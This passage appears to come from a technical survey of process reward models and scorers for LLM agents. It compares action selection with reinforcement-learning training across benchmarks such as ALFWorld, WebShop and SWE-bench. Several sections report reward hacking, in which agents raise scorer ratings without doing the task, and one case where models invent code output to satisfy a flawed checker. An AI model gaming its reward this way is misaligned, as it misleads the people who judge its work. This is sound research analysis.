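These experiments also give better evidence that running code helps the reviewer check work. The best of Qwen's five attempts averaged 69.0 when the reviewer could run code and 63.0 when it could only read files, a difference Naik and colleagues found statistically significant.

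When DataPRM replaced the reviewer, the agent did worse than with no reviewer. The best-of-five average fell from 60.8 to 54.6 on the easier competitions and from 25.5 to 23.1 on the harder ones. DataPRM judges whether each step is correct, so it can easily miss faults that span many steps, such as settling for the first model that works. The competitions also differed from the tasks it was built for, since Qiu and colleagues designed it for data analysis and left model-training tasks out of their selection tests.

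## The same reward model used to train the agent and to select its actions

In the SWE-Gym experiment, the agent learned from other models' successful attempts, and the researchers added a scorer only after training. A developer can also use the same scorer twice, first as the reward in reinforcement learning and then to select the trained agent's actions. Selection usually still helps after this training, although in theory both uses lead towards the same optimum, which would make selection redundant. However, training on a scorer can also teach the agent the scorer's mistakes.

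### Three rounds of training on ALFWorld

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduced a method called AgentPRM. It starts from a Llama agent with 3 billion parameters that has already learned household chores by imitation, and repeats three stages:

1. The agent makes 10,000 attempts at training chores, several for each chore. For each action in each state, the program averages the rewards of all the attempts that included it. This average is the action's value label.
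2. A scorer built on the same Llama model learns to predict the labels.
3. The agent samples two actions in a state, the scorer ranks them, and preference learning makes the better one more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to its behaviour at the start of the round, because the scorer has only seen attempts by that version of the agent.

The table gives success rates on 134 new chores. Selection means that a reward model chooses among 16 actions at every step. After each round, this is the same reward model that was just used to train the agent.

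| Agent | Alone | With selection | Extra chores completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9 | 67.9 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 4 |

The first scorer added 3.0 points by selection alone, 9.0 by training alone and 19.4 by both. As with AgentRM's fine-tuned agent on WebShop, the combination gained more than the sum of the two, probably in part because training stopped well short of the optimum. After training, the agent proposed good actions more often but still didn't reliably choose them, so the scorer had many choices left to correct. With 134 chores, only the 14-chore gain from adding selection to the trained agent is clearly larger than chance would produce, at about two standard errors.

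Selecting actions with the reward model added little after the later training rounds. Choudhury attributes this partly to the small number of remaining failures and partly to the agent having learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

A variant of the method needs no rewards. Its scorer learns from 10,000 expert demonstrations to tell an expert's actions from the agent's own. After one round, this agent completed 82.8% of the chores without selection and 88.0% when the scorer selected its actions.

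### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) used the same name, *AgentPRM*, for a different method. They argue that a scorer for agents should capture both an action's promise (its Q-value) and its progress (how much it improves on the previous situation). If the environment responds predictably and gives a reward only at the end, the value of a state equals the Q-value of the action that led there. Progress is then the difference between two consecutive Q-values, which equals the advantage.

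The scorer still outputs a single number, its estimate $\hat Q$ of the Q-value. Progress affects only the training loss, which compares the estimates with the labels $Q$:

$$\tfrac12\left(\hat Q_t-Q_t\right)^2+\left[(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})-(Q_t-Q_{t-1})\right]^2.$$

Suppose two consecutive actions have labels of 0.5 and 0.7. One scorer predicts 0.6 and 0.8, and another predicts 0.6 for both. Each prediction is wrong by 0.1, so the first term is the same for both scorers. But the second term penalises the second scorer for predicting no change when the labels rise by 0.2.

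The method also needs fewer tokens to label actions, because it uses the scorer's own predictions for neighbouring steps to help label each one. The usual procedure is to finish the task many times from every step. With 16 completions per step, that procedure used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and produced a slightly worse scorer.

The next table shows success rates on 100 WebShop tasks with beam search. The beam width is both the number of attempts kept and the number of actions sampled from each. On its own, the smaller agent scored 30.5% after imitation and 39.0% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while the larger agent scored 46.0% and 48.0%.

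| Agent | Scorer | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Outcome reward model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Promise only | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Promise and progress | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Promise only | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Promise and progress | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

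At width 8, the full method added about 30 points for both agents, though sampling up to 64 actions per step takes a lot of computation. On TextCraft, a crafting game that takes up to 20 steps, the larger agent improved from 29.8% to 56.7%, but the smaller one improved only from 27.8% to 32.9%, no better than with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This fits the pattern that weak agents gain little on long tasks.

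The outcome reward model made the smaller agent perform worse, and more so with a wider search. The reward model was trained on finished attempts but was used to rate unfinished ones. The more candidates it rates, the more likely one of them is to score far above its real value.

Xi and colleagues also used their scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning with PPO, on TextCraft and the grid world BabyAI. The reward for a whole attempt was the scorer's rating of the final step, so training did not directly use the ratings of earlier steps. They report steadier and faster improvement than with the other scorers. They did not report using the scorer to select the trained agent's actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would still have helped.

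### How much guidance adds after imitation

The published algorithm for QLASS, Lin and colleagues' method for guiding an imitation-trained agent, makes several guided attempts and keeps the one with the highest true reward, which nobody would know in real use. The reported gains look large, but it is fairer to compare QLASS with the best of six unguided attempts, also selected by true reward and given the same computing budget.

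| Test | Imitation only | Best of 6, unguided | Guided | Scorer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 2.4 of 7.2 |
| SciWorld, familiar | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.3 | 5.1 of 7.9 |
| SciWorld, new | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 8.8 of 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 60.0 | 62.1 | 77.9 | 15.8 of 17.9 |
| ALFWorld, new | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 | 13.4 of 15.6 |

The scorer accounts for almost all of the gain on ALFWorld, but two-thirds of the gain on WebShop comes from having several attempts and knowing which one succeeded.

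Guidance helped more when demonstrations were scarce. With about half of the WebShop demonstrations, the imitation-trained agent scored 21.7. Six unguided attempts raised the score to 47.1, and guidance raised it to 67.3. Further training with ETO worked about as well, at 66.7, so an agent with few demonstrations can recover with either method.

### Using the scorer only in training

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a scorer to select actions. Its method trains agents to operate websites from screenshots. In each of ten rounds, the agent tries 256 tasks on live sites, and the system stores the pages it reaches. The agent then proposes several actions for each stored page without carrying them out. A vision-language model judges each action correct or incorrect from the screenshot, which has the target of any proposed click marked on it. GRPO then makes the actions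 judged correct more likely.

The agent can therefore learn from pages it reached in failed attempts, where no correct action is recorded. On the WebVoyager benchmark, PRO-CUA raised the 4-billion-parameter agent from 27.5% to 42.4%. Training the agent to imitate its own successes raised it only to 29.7%, and rewarding actions that matched those in its successful attempts raised it to 34.7%. On a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the matching method did slightly better than PRO-CUA, at 29.9% to 28.8%.

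They argue for using the scorer only in training because each judgement then changes the weights only slightly, and errors can average out over many pages and actions. When the scorer selects actions, a single wrong preference decides what the agent does next. They support this argument with a test of two scorers. Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70% of actions and GPT-5-mini about half, yet the agents they trained scored 36.6% and 36.8%. GRPO compares each action with the average of its group, so a scorer that is equally lenient towards every action does no harm.

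The test shows that training tolerates leniency. He and colleagues report no run in which the same scorers selected actions, so the test does not show whether training tolerates errors better than selection does.

### Which errors average out

Whether averaging works depends on the kind of error. Suppose a scorer accepts correct actions with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR, and its errors are otherwise random. The expected reward of an action is then

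$$\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Comparing actions within a group removes the constant. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, correct actions lead by 0.4 instead of 1, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that learning reverses only if the difference is negative. This is the same quantity, TPR + TNR − 1, that determines the gain from verification.

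The argument of He and colleagues is therefore right for random errors. If a reward model picks the wrong action in 20% of close choices, it will keep making those errors when used to select actions, but an agent trained on its judgements can learn to pick the right action nearly every time.

Real scorers also make consistent errors. WebArbiter, for example, ranks hovering over a button above clicking it. If a scorer makes this error on every page of that kind, averaging over a thousand such pages won't remove it. Training with that scorer would teach the agent to hover, even after the developer removed the scorer.

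Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers while deliberately corrupting the checker that rewarded their answers. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and caught up. But when the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy stalled, because after about 50 training steps almost every answer earned the reward.

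In *Checking the Checkers*, the worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A checker can cause collapse even if it accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes a rare trigger common.

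Consistent errors are less dangerous when the model can't easily produce more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model's accuracy on new problems barely changed.

### Reward hacking by training and by selection

An agent hacks the reward when it raises its score without doing the task better. Choudhury saw this on ALFWorld, where an agent trained with a scorer built from 10,000 attempts fell from an 82% success rate to 70% after about 400 training steps, while the scorer's ratings kept rising. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not help detect the problem, because all their ratings rose together. Retraining the scorer on the new agent's attempts, as the three-stage loop does in every round, let the agent improve further.

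Selection also exploits a scorer's errors, but not as much as training can, because best-of-$n$ makes an action at most $n$ times as likely. Suppose an agent takes some useless action once in 1,000 steps, and the scorer gives that action 1.0 and every other action 0.5. Best-of-5 would choose it in about 0.5% of steps, while ideal training with $\beta = 0.05$ would raise its probability to 96%. Wider search makes selection exploit such errors more, as happened with the outcome reward model on WebShop.

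Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found direct evidence that a scorer can work well for selection and still fail as a training reward. They compared two scorers for coding agents that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

Training depends on the scores of all the attempts, not just on which one ranks first. The scorer that failed was worse overall at separating correct attempts from wrong ones, and its scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual chance of success. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues expect, but their reward was a yes-or-no verdict on each action, while Shum and colleagues used graded scores for whole attempts.

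Using a true check alongside the scorer limits the damage. An agent trained on the final SWE-RM scorer's score plus a reward for passing the tests solved 54.8% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for one trained with the tests alone, a difference of about one standard error. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the arithmetic experiments, using the perfect checker at every tenth training step delayed progress but kept it from plateauing, while preventing collapse required the perfect checker at every second step.

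When SWE-RM selected among 32 attempts, it also removed a similar share of failures for a weaker and a stronger agent. It raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, removing 21% of its failures, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, removing 23%. In the CER experiment, SWE-RM added only about 3 points. There it chose among 8 attempts, and the agents were newer models than those in its training data, which included attempts by Qwen3-Coder.

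### Turning guided attempts into training data

A developer can also keep part of the gain from selection without running the scorer on every task:

1. Let the guided agent attempt a set of training tasks.
2. Discard the attempts that failed, if the true reward is available.
3. Fine-tune the agent to imitate the actions that the scorer selected.
4. Use the fine-tuned agent with a single sample per step.

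In the shopping example with three possible actions, best-of-5 raised the probability of clicking the sandals from 0.30 to 0.83. An agent that imitated the selected actions perfectly would click the sandals with probability 0.83 using one sample. Guiding this new agent with the same scorer would raise the probability above 0.999. But a scorer that wrongly ranked the pumps first would raise their probability from 0.50 to 0.97 in one round, and the agent would learn that error through imitation. Discarding failed attempts before training removes many such errors, but not wasted steps in attempts that eventually succeeded.

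Lin and colleagues used QLASS to guide an agent's attempts, added those attempts to the expert demonstrations, and retrained the agent on both. The retrained agent did better than one retrained on unguided attempts that had succeeded by the true reward, and better than agents retrained on attempts guided by scorers trained on simpler value labels. The guided attempts therefore contained useful information beyond whether they succeeded.

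Even a few examples of reward hacking in the training data can lead a model to hack during later reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first imitated solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the solutions by true reward prevented this.

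### When training becomes cheaper

Training is a single large cost, while guidance adds a small cost to every task. The two are equal when

$$\text{number of tasks}=\frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{extra cost of guidance per task}}.$$

At an invented price of 1 cent per attempt, the 30,000 attempts in Choudhury's three-round loop cost $300. Updating the weights of the agent and the scorers adds an assumed $600, so training costs $900 in total. Selecting among 16 actions makes the agent write 16 times as much, which adds 15 cents per task. Training is therefore cheaper after 900 / 0.15 = 6,000 tasks.

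The break-even point depends strongly on the assumptions. With 5 candidates per step instead of 16, guidance adds only 4 cents per task, and the break-even point rises to 22,500 tasks. Counting the scorer's own computation would lower it. Guidance also needs a scorer, so if building the first one accounts for $200 of the $900, both options include that amount, and the break-even point with 16 candidates falls to about 4,700 tasks. The amount of training data is also uncertain, because Choudhury gives both 10,000 and 70,000 attempts per round for the same results. With 70,000 attempts and all training costs seven times as high, the break-even point with 16 candidates rises from 6,000 to 42,000 tasks.

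The formula also assumes that both options work equally well. On ALFWorld, the fully trained agent completed 88.1% of chores alone, while guidance brought the untrained agent only to 67.9%, so training could be worth its price long before the break-even point. Guidance can still be added to a trained agent, but each additional success costs more as training progresses. At 15 cents per chore, guiding the agent on all 134 test chores costs about $20. This added 14 completed chores after the first round of training, at $1.44 each, and four after the third, at about $5 each.

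## A fine-tuned model turned into a scorer

Fine-tuning an agent with reinforcement learning can also produce a scorer. The training makes good actions more likely, so the change in an action's probability can be used to estimate how good the action is. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage. It is the log of the ratio between the action's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. If training reached its optimum, this score equals the advantage up to a constant factor. Choosing among finished attempts by this score raised the average success rates of two agents already trained this way by 5.4 and 7.5 points.

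### Computing the score

To score an attempt, a developer runs both models over its text and records how much more likely each token the agent wrote is under the trained model than under the other. Neither model has to generate any text. The developer then combines the token scores into a score for each step, and the step scores into a score for the attempt. Each time, the combining rule can be an average, a minimum or a maximum, for example.

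Computing the log-ratio requires the weights of both models, but few companies publish the model from just before reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues therefore mostly used the original pre-trained model as the reference. The log-ratio then reflects all training after pre-training, including imitation of examples.

The trained model's own probabilities are a poorer guide than the log-ratios, because they also depend on how common a phrase is. In one airline conversation where the agent correctly refused to cancel a booking, the trained model gave low probabilities to the agent's correct tool calls, perhaps because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. The reference model gave them even lower probabilities, so their log-ratios were positive.

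### Why the reward is lost and the advantage survives

In text that only grows token by token, the log-ratios of a complete attempt add up to its reward minus the value of the starting state. Customers and websites respond unpredictably. For a single action that earns reward $r$ and leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the log-ratio times $\beta$ is then

$$r+\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]-V(s).$$

The middle term is an average over all the states that might follow, but the next step starts from the value of the state that did follow. The two therefore no longer cancel when the steps are added up, and the remaining values can't be recovered from the models' probabilities.

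Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give these leftover terms a simple meaning. Leaving out the training penalty and any discounting of later rewards,

$$\text{total reward}=V(s_0)+\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]\Big).$$

The first sum is the agent's skill and the second is its luck. Suppose an airline agent has a 50% chance of success and asks the customer for a booking number. The customer is equally likely to find the number or not, and the chance of success becomes 90% if they find it and 30% if they don't. The average chance after asking is 60%, so asking has an advantage of +0.10 whatever the customer replies. The luck is +0.30 if the customer finds the number and −0.30 if not.

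The advantage compares actions before the environment responds. Both the Q-value and the state's value already average over the possible responses, so the advantage can still be used without knowing how likely each response is. But best-of-N should pick an attempt that succeeded, whether by skill or by luck, so even exact advantages can fall short of the oracle ceiling when luck affects the outcome.

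The proof assumes that training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. Some training methods omit this penalty and instead clip each update to keep the ratio of new to old probabilities close to 1. Oh and colleagues show that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 keeps the KL divergence below about 0.02. This bound supports the method less firmly, because clipping limits only one update at a time and hundreds of updates can add up to a large change.

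### Choosing among eight attempts

The main test used Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with its own pre-trained version as the reference. The three benchmarks were BFCL, which tests sequences of tool calls; AgentDojo, which has office tasks such as email and banking; and τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated airline customers. The table gives success rates, with eight sampled attempts per task.

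| Benchmark (tasks) | Agent | Greedy | Random pick | Progress advantage | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (200) | Gemma | 19.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL (200) | Qwen | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop (100) | Gemma | 32.0 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop (100) | Qwen | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (97) | Gemma | 48.5 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| AgentDojo (97) | Qwen | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
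| τ²-bench airline (50) | Gemma | 34.0 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| τ²-bench airline (50) | Qwen | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | Gemma | 33.4 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Average | Qwen | 54.6 | 54.7 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

A perfect scorer would have added 12.0 points to Gemma's greedy average. The progress advantage added 5.4, or 45% of that. For Qwen, it added 7.5 of a possible 12.9 points, or 58%. Each agent had its own scorer, so the difference doesn't show whether stronger agents benefit more.

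All of the gain over greedy output came from WebShop and the airline tasks. Some of it came from sampling alone, since a random pick raised Gemma's WebShop score by 9.6 of the 13 points gained. On AgentDojo, greedy output beat every scorer. Eight sampled attempts together solved no more tasks than one greedy attempt, so even a perfect scorer could only have matched greedy output. The progress advantage recovered about half of the loss from sampling. A developer should therefore check that several sampled attempts together solve more tasks than one greedy attempt before adding a scorer.

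General-purpose trained reward models did little or no better than a random pick. ThinkPRM-14B, trained on mathematics, beat it by 0.5 points for Gemma and 0.2 for Qwen. WildReward-8B, trained on chatbot conversations, matched it, and the smaller ThinkPRM-7B scored more than 2 points below it.

This result seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that log-ratio scorers generalise worse than conventional ones, and with AgentRM, where a log-ratio scorer trained for the purpose did worse than a value scorer. Each of those comparisons used scorers built from the same language model, and Razin and colleagues also kept the training data the same. Here the other scorers were trained on chat and mathematics, while the progress advantage drew on the post-training of models meant to use tools. The test shows that this post-training contains useful information about agent tasks, but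 it gives little evidence about which form of scorer is better.

The gains are also somewhat overstated. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token and step scores, and reported the best one for each agent and benchmark. With only 50 airline tasks, at least one is likely to look good by chance. When they used the same one everywhere, the method still ranked first of eight, but its average rank slipped from 1.50 to 2.44. They chose it on the same tests and report only its rank, so the size of the gain under a fixed rule is unknown. Choosing the rule on separate practice tasks would give a fairer estimate.

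### Scoring another model's attempts

Oh and colleagues also used the Gemma4-4B pair to score airline attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They measured the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The Gemma pair reached 0.754 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own pair reached 0.720, and 0.727 for Qwen3-14B, whose own pair reached 0.739. A scorer from another company's smaller model therefore did about as well as the agent's own pair. As with the scorer by Zhai and colleagues, a developer could in principle use an open pair to guide a closed agent.

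The test is weaker evidence of transfer to stronger agents than the model sizes suggest. Gemma4-4B, the scorer, solved 34% of these tasks. The 9-billion-parameter agent solved 60%, but the 14-billion-parameter agent solved only 12%, so only the smaller agent was stronger than the scorer. The test also used one attempt per task, so a scorer can do well on it by giving higher scores on easy tasks, which doesn't help in choosing among several attempts at the same task.

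Oh and colleagues also turned task-specific training into a scorer. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 WebShop tasks, where picking an attempt at random succeeded 31% of the time and the ceiling was 45%. Picking by the progress advantage from general post-training succeeded 35% of the time. They then trained a copy of the agent on WebShop with GRPO and scored the original's attempts by the log-ratio between the copy and the original, which raised the success rate to 38%. Their reproduction of the AgentPRM scorer by Xi, Liao and colleagues reached 33%. These differences amount to a few tasks each.

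Anyone who has trained such a copy can also use it as the agent. This may work far better, since Xi, Guo and colleagues found large gains from reinforcement learning on WebShop. A scorer made from task-specific training is therefore most useful for guiding a different agent whose weights the developer can't change.

### Tests with the true reference model

Using the pre-trained model as the reference departs from the theory. To measure how much this hurts performance, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves on two puzzle games, so that they had the exact model from before training. The games were Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes and every move has a predictable result, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice and the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. The scorer chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles.

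On Sokoban, scoring with the true reference selected a successful attempt on every puzzle. Using the pre-trained model as the reference beat random selection by only 4.1 points. Averaging the pre-trained model's weights with those of the trained model produced a reference that closed about 60% of the gap. The published results with pre-trained references may therefore understate what a company could achieve with its own intermediate models.

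On FrozenLake, all three references gave similar gains and stayed far below the ceiling. This fits the split into skill and luck, because the scorer can identify a sensible move, but that move still fails one time in five.

### Why the trained agent can still improve

Selecting actions by the signal used in training isn't redundant, even when training has reached its optimum, because the penalty preserves some of the agent's old behavior. The trained probability is proportional to the old probability times $e^{Q/\beta}$, so a common mediocre action can remain more likely than a rare good one. The log-ratio corrects for this by dividing out the old probability.

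The table shows an invented case with $\beta=0.2$.

| Action | Old probability | Q-value | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Better action | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Bad action | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A greedy agent always takes the usual action. The log-ratio ranks the better action first, and eight samples include it 91% of the time.

Selection by log-ratio thus acts like more training with a weaker penalty. Multiplying the trained probabilities by $e^{A/\beta}$ once more gives exactly the agent that training with half the penalty would produce. In the earlier shopping example, this raises the probability of clicking the sandals from 83% to 97%. It also removes some of the penalty's protection. If the training reward contained errors, the log-ratio contains them too, and selection will favour them further.

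Real training also stops short of the optimum, which leaves more for selection to correct. Rafailov and colleagues found the same effect in single answers, where a simple beam search improved the output of a DPO-trained model using only the model's own probabilities as scores.

### How much room training leaves

Training also reduces how much selecting among attempts can help. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. After post-training, more tasks succeeded on every attempt, but more also failed on every attempt. A scorer can only help on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. With Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, the share of such tasks, measured over 128 attempts each, fell from 87.6% to 30.0%.

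They found the same pattern after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two puzzle games.

| Game | Agent | Single attempt | At least one of 128 | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Before training | 20.7 | 76.6 | 55.9 |
| Sokoban | After PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 8.5 |
| FrozenLake | Before training | 26.3 | 89.1 | 62.8 |
| FrozenLake | After PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 | 10.4 |

With a perfect scorer choosing among 128 attempts, the untrained agent would beat the trained one on both games. Real scorers are much less accurate. A scorer that achieved half of the improvement possible with a perfect one, roughly as the progress advantage did with eight attempts, would bring the untrained agent to 48.7% on Sokoban and 57.7% on FrozenLake. The trained agent gets 46.5% and 63.7% with a single attempt.

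*Sharpening Tax* describes a training method that avoids some of the loss by sampling more randomly on tasks the agent keeps failing and less randomly on those it has mastered. The PPO agent trained this way scored 61.1% on Sokoban in a single attempt and solved 69.7% of the puzzles at least once.

### From whole attempts to single actions

Best-of-8 has to start each conversation from the beginning eight times, which is possible with a simulated airline customer but wouldn't be with a real one. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, describe the same problem for agents that work on a user's own computer, which can't be copied for every attempt.

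In theory, the progress advantage should suit step-level selection better than selection among finished attempts. The candidate steps start from the same state, and the environment has not yet responded, so luck can't distort the comparison. But Oh and colleagues selected only whole attempts. Their closest test of judging single actions was to try to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents by picking the step with the lowest score. On one of the benchmark's two parts, this method did nearly as well as a model trained for the task.

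Bhandari and colleagues used a stronger language model, not trained for scoring, to select single actions for recent post-trained agents. They tested two agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with four attempts per task, and averaged the results over two scorers.

| Agent | Unguided | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |

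Selection prevented at most 15% of the weaker agent's failures and 17% of the stronger one's. Qwen submitted fewer wrong solutions, while K2-Horizon ran out of room in its context window less often. Guided attempts took 40% to 50% fewer steps, partly because the scorer gave higher scores to actions that changed or tested something than to those that only read files.

The guided agents still used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the unguided ones. The scorer alone wrote between 67,000 and 125,000 tokens per attempt. A log-ratio needs no written reasoning, so it could considerably reduce the tokens needed for step-level selection. But both of these scorers solve more Terminal-Bench tasks than the agents they guided, and a log-ratio would have to work without a stronger model's extra knowledge.
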